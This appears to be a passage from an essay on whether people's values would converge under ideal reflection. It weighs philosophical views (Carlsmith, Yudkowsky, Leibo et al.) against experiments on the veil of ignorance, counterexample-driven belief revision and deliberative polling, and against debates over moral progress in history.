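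Suppose Ivan is torn between loyalty to his family and equal concern for strangers. He could spend ten years either doing aid work or raising children, and then study the same books on ethics. Either way, he would learn true and relevant things. After aid work he might come to see family loyalty as a prejudice, while after raising children he might think that someone without it has failed to understand love. In either case, he might also think that the path he took had prepared him better for moral thought.

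We can't choose between the two procedures by asking which one an idealised Ivan would prefer. That would be circular, because we need a procedure to say who the idealised Ivan is. If we pick neither, what he would value may be indeterminate. Treating our values as something we can only wait to discover is the mistake of passivity. Carlsmith concludes that we can still make mistakes about how to get what we already value, and can still learn from what other versions of ourselves would think. But he adds that "you must actively create yourself".

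Yudkowsky had noticed the same difficulty. He wrote that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and that this would be acceptable as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. This may be sensible for a designer, but it means giving up the claim that everyone would reach the same values.

The objection is serious only to the extent that different procedures for reflection lead people to different conclusions. Under any sensible procedure, Fred would learn that the diamond is in box B, and under most, a slaveholder would probably learn that his slaves suffer as he would. Nobody knows how many of our values depend on which procedure we use.

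Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) prefer an approach to AI that does not depend on people's values converging. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They call this assumption optional and doubtful, and complain that much work on making AI behave ethically relies on it implicitly. They instead treat lasting disagreement as normal and propose that AI systems follow norms suited to each setting and community. These norms would keep changing, and many centres of authority would share control.

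Institutions that can manage disagreement would still work if people's values eventually converged, whereas a single moral code could do great harm if they never did. But communities with different values still need some agreement to live together. At the least, they have to accept that they should not settle their disputes by force, and decide what to do about a community that mistreats its own members.

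### Choosing principles without knowing your place

Experiments can remove some sources of bias, though they can't give anyone perfect knowledge. John Rawls proposed that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this idea with groups of five, mostly students, in the United States, Canada and Poland, and reported the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992).

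Each group considered several principles for distributing income. The invented societies below show how the main principles differ. Each society has three income classes of equal size.

| Income in thousands | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society X | 10 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Society Y | 18 | 32 | 58 | 36 |
| Society Z | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

Someone who wants the highest average income chooses X. Someone who follows Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible chooses Z. A third principle is to guarantee a minimum income and then maximise the average, which means choosing Y if the minimum is 15. The groups could also choose to limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

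Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. The experimenters then randomly assigned each member to an income class and paid them accordingly. Although the groups came from countries with very different economic systems, more than three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose Rawls's principle.

Reflection may not have produced much of this agreement, because the guaranteed minimum was already popular before the discussions began. The groups also had a reason to compromise, since failing to agree meant leaving their pay to chance. And they set different minimums, which can matter as much as the choice of principle. In the invented example, groups that agreed on a guaranteed minimum would choose X if they set it at 10 and Z if they set it at 20, and these are the societies that the other two principles recommend.

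The veil also removes conflict by design. Once nobody knows who will be poor, the rich and the poor have the same interests, and any remaining disagreement is mostly about how much risk to accept. We can't tell from such choices whether people would still agree once they knew their place in society.

### Revising a principle after one counterexample

People sometimes adjust their principles in the way Rawls's account of reflective equilibrium describes. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) report two experiments in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle, but an overwhelming majority of people rejected what it required in one dilemma. After considering that dilemma, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted several hours.

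The participants seem to have noticed a conflict and reduced it, which suggests that reflection can make people more coherent. The result offers less support for convergence, because the researchers chose a case that counts against the principle. If they had chosen one in which killing one person saves a hundred, participants might have kept the principle and come to doubt their objections to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affected which principles even philosophers endorsed. Two people with the same initial values could therefore become more coherent but end up with different values, just because they considered different counterexamples.

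### Does discussion bring people together?

Discussion exposes people to counterexamples they wouldn't have found alone, but its effects depend heavily on who takes part. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged discussions in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People talked with others from their own city about climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the groups in Boulder became more liberal and those in Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of each group also became more alike in their views, even as the gap between the cities grew.

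A larger experiment in 2019, called America in One Room, had the opposite result. James Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on the issues that had divided them most and disliked each other less.

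The contrast suggests that people are more likely to converge when they hear good arguments from both sides. But even well-run discussions don't reliably produce agreement. Robert Luskin and colleagues studied small groups in 21 deliberative polls, which follow much the same format, and found that members' opinions did not routinely become more alike or more extreme. This should reassure people who worry about social pressure, but it also means that informed discussion often leaves people disagreeing about as much as before.

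Discussion can help people agree on what their disagreement is about, even if they still want different things. Suppose three people want low, medium and high public spending. If each prefers options closer to their own favourite, the medium option will beat either of the others in a majority vote, so the majority's preferences don't form a cycle. Christian List and colleagues (2013) found that deliberative polls tended to bring people's rankings closer to fitting a single scale like this one, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

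Most of these studies also asked about policies. If a voter changes her mind about immigration after learning what immigrants pay in tax, she may be applying the same values to better information. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowing more would remove some disagreements. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to people who knew the same facts and weighed them differently.

### Does moral history show convergence?

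In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Huemer thinks that societies' moral views have moved in one direction. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, stopped torturing criminals, given women the vote and given up colonies. These changes all reflect greater respect for individuals and greater equality between them. Huemer argues that the best explanation is that people have gradually overcome their biases and recognised moral truths.

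Alexander replies with a fictional dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals*. Its sceptic, Berenice, points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. Countries copy one another, so their agreement is not independent. The apparent direction of history also depends on when we look. Someone writing in 1750 could have noted three centuries of growing colonialism and concluded that colonialism was morally right.

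Berenice thinks changing circumstances explain the trend better. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that countries tend to adopt more liberal values as they grow richer. She also suggests that disease once made it useful to avoid strangers and condemn casual sex, and that antibiotics and sanitation made these attitudes less necessary. She observes that the Americans who defended slavery mostly lived where cotton would grow, and predicts that people will quickly come to believe in animal rights once meat can be grown in a vat.

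Huemer objected that evolution is unlikely to have produced a gene that makes people liberal only in rich societies, since nearly all our ancestors were poor. Berenice rightly replies that people can respond to new circumstances without having a specific adaptation for them. For example, no gene makes people take a plane when they are in a hurry and a bus when they want to save money.

Her account of slavery is less convincing, because some people did give up profitable injustices. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it in 1807. If so, the campaign against it must have done more than justify a change in economic interests. Britain could bear the cost more easily than a planter whose whole income came from slaves, so both explanations may be partly true.

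History supports the convergence thesis only if people also came to agree for the right reasons. Sobel lists other causes of past agreement, including faulty arguments, persuasive speakers and a shared upbringing. Many people who might have objected were also too weak to do so. He asks for cases in which radically different cultures converged through sound and well-informed argument. Huemer's examples don't clearly meet this standard, because they come mostly from Western countries and places they influenced. The trend isn't universal either, as Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved further apart on many questions since 1981.

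Even Berenice makes a limited concession at the end, when she suggests that concern about harm may always have been the value that would dominate "all else being equal", and that only now has all else been equal. This is a kind of convergence thesis, but it attributes convergence to comfort and safety, where Smith attributed it to reason. Prosperity, however, is also a circumstance that shapes people's values. Berenice herself says the old morality would return almost at once if civilisation collapsed, and it isn't obvious why the values people have when they are safe should count as more truly theirs than the ones they have in danger.

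### Real and ideal reflection

Studies of deliberation can show how people respond to a little reflection, but they can neither confirm nor refute a claim about decades of it. Yudkowsky imagined giving someone new knowledge, letting her think for a year and seeing what she believed after another fifty years of growing up. The groups in *Choosing Justice* talked for part of a session, and the voters in America in One Room met for a long weekend. Participants in both studies learned only a few of the relevant facts, kept the same temperaments and interests, and knew they would soon go home to the same friends.

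Professional philosophers provide a partial test, since many have spent years on these questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 of them in 2020. Roughly 31 per cent favoured consequentialism (the view that only outcomes determine what is right), 32 per cent favoured theories based on duties, and 37 per cent favoured those based on virtues. They agreed much more about the experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give people any experiences they wanted. About 77 per cent would refuse to enter it, and 13 per cent would enter. But members of the public refuse at similar rates, so we can't assume that reflection produced this agreement.

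The philosophers' disagreement about theories is evidence that long study doesn't quickly produce agreement. It is weaker evidence about where study would eventually lead, partly because philosophers advance their careers by defending distinctive positions. Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was too young for anyone to predict whether people would come to agree about it, as they do in mathematics. Smith shared Parfit's hope for agreement, but Sobel notes that the youth of non-religious ethics undercuts Smith's appeal to history, because much past moral agreement rested on religious authority.
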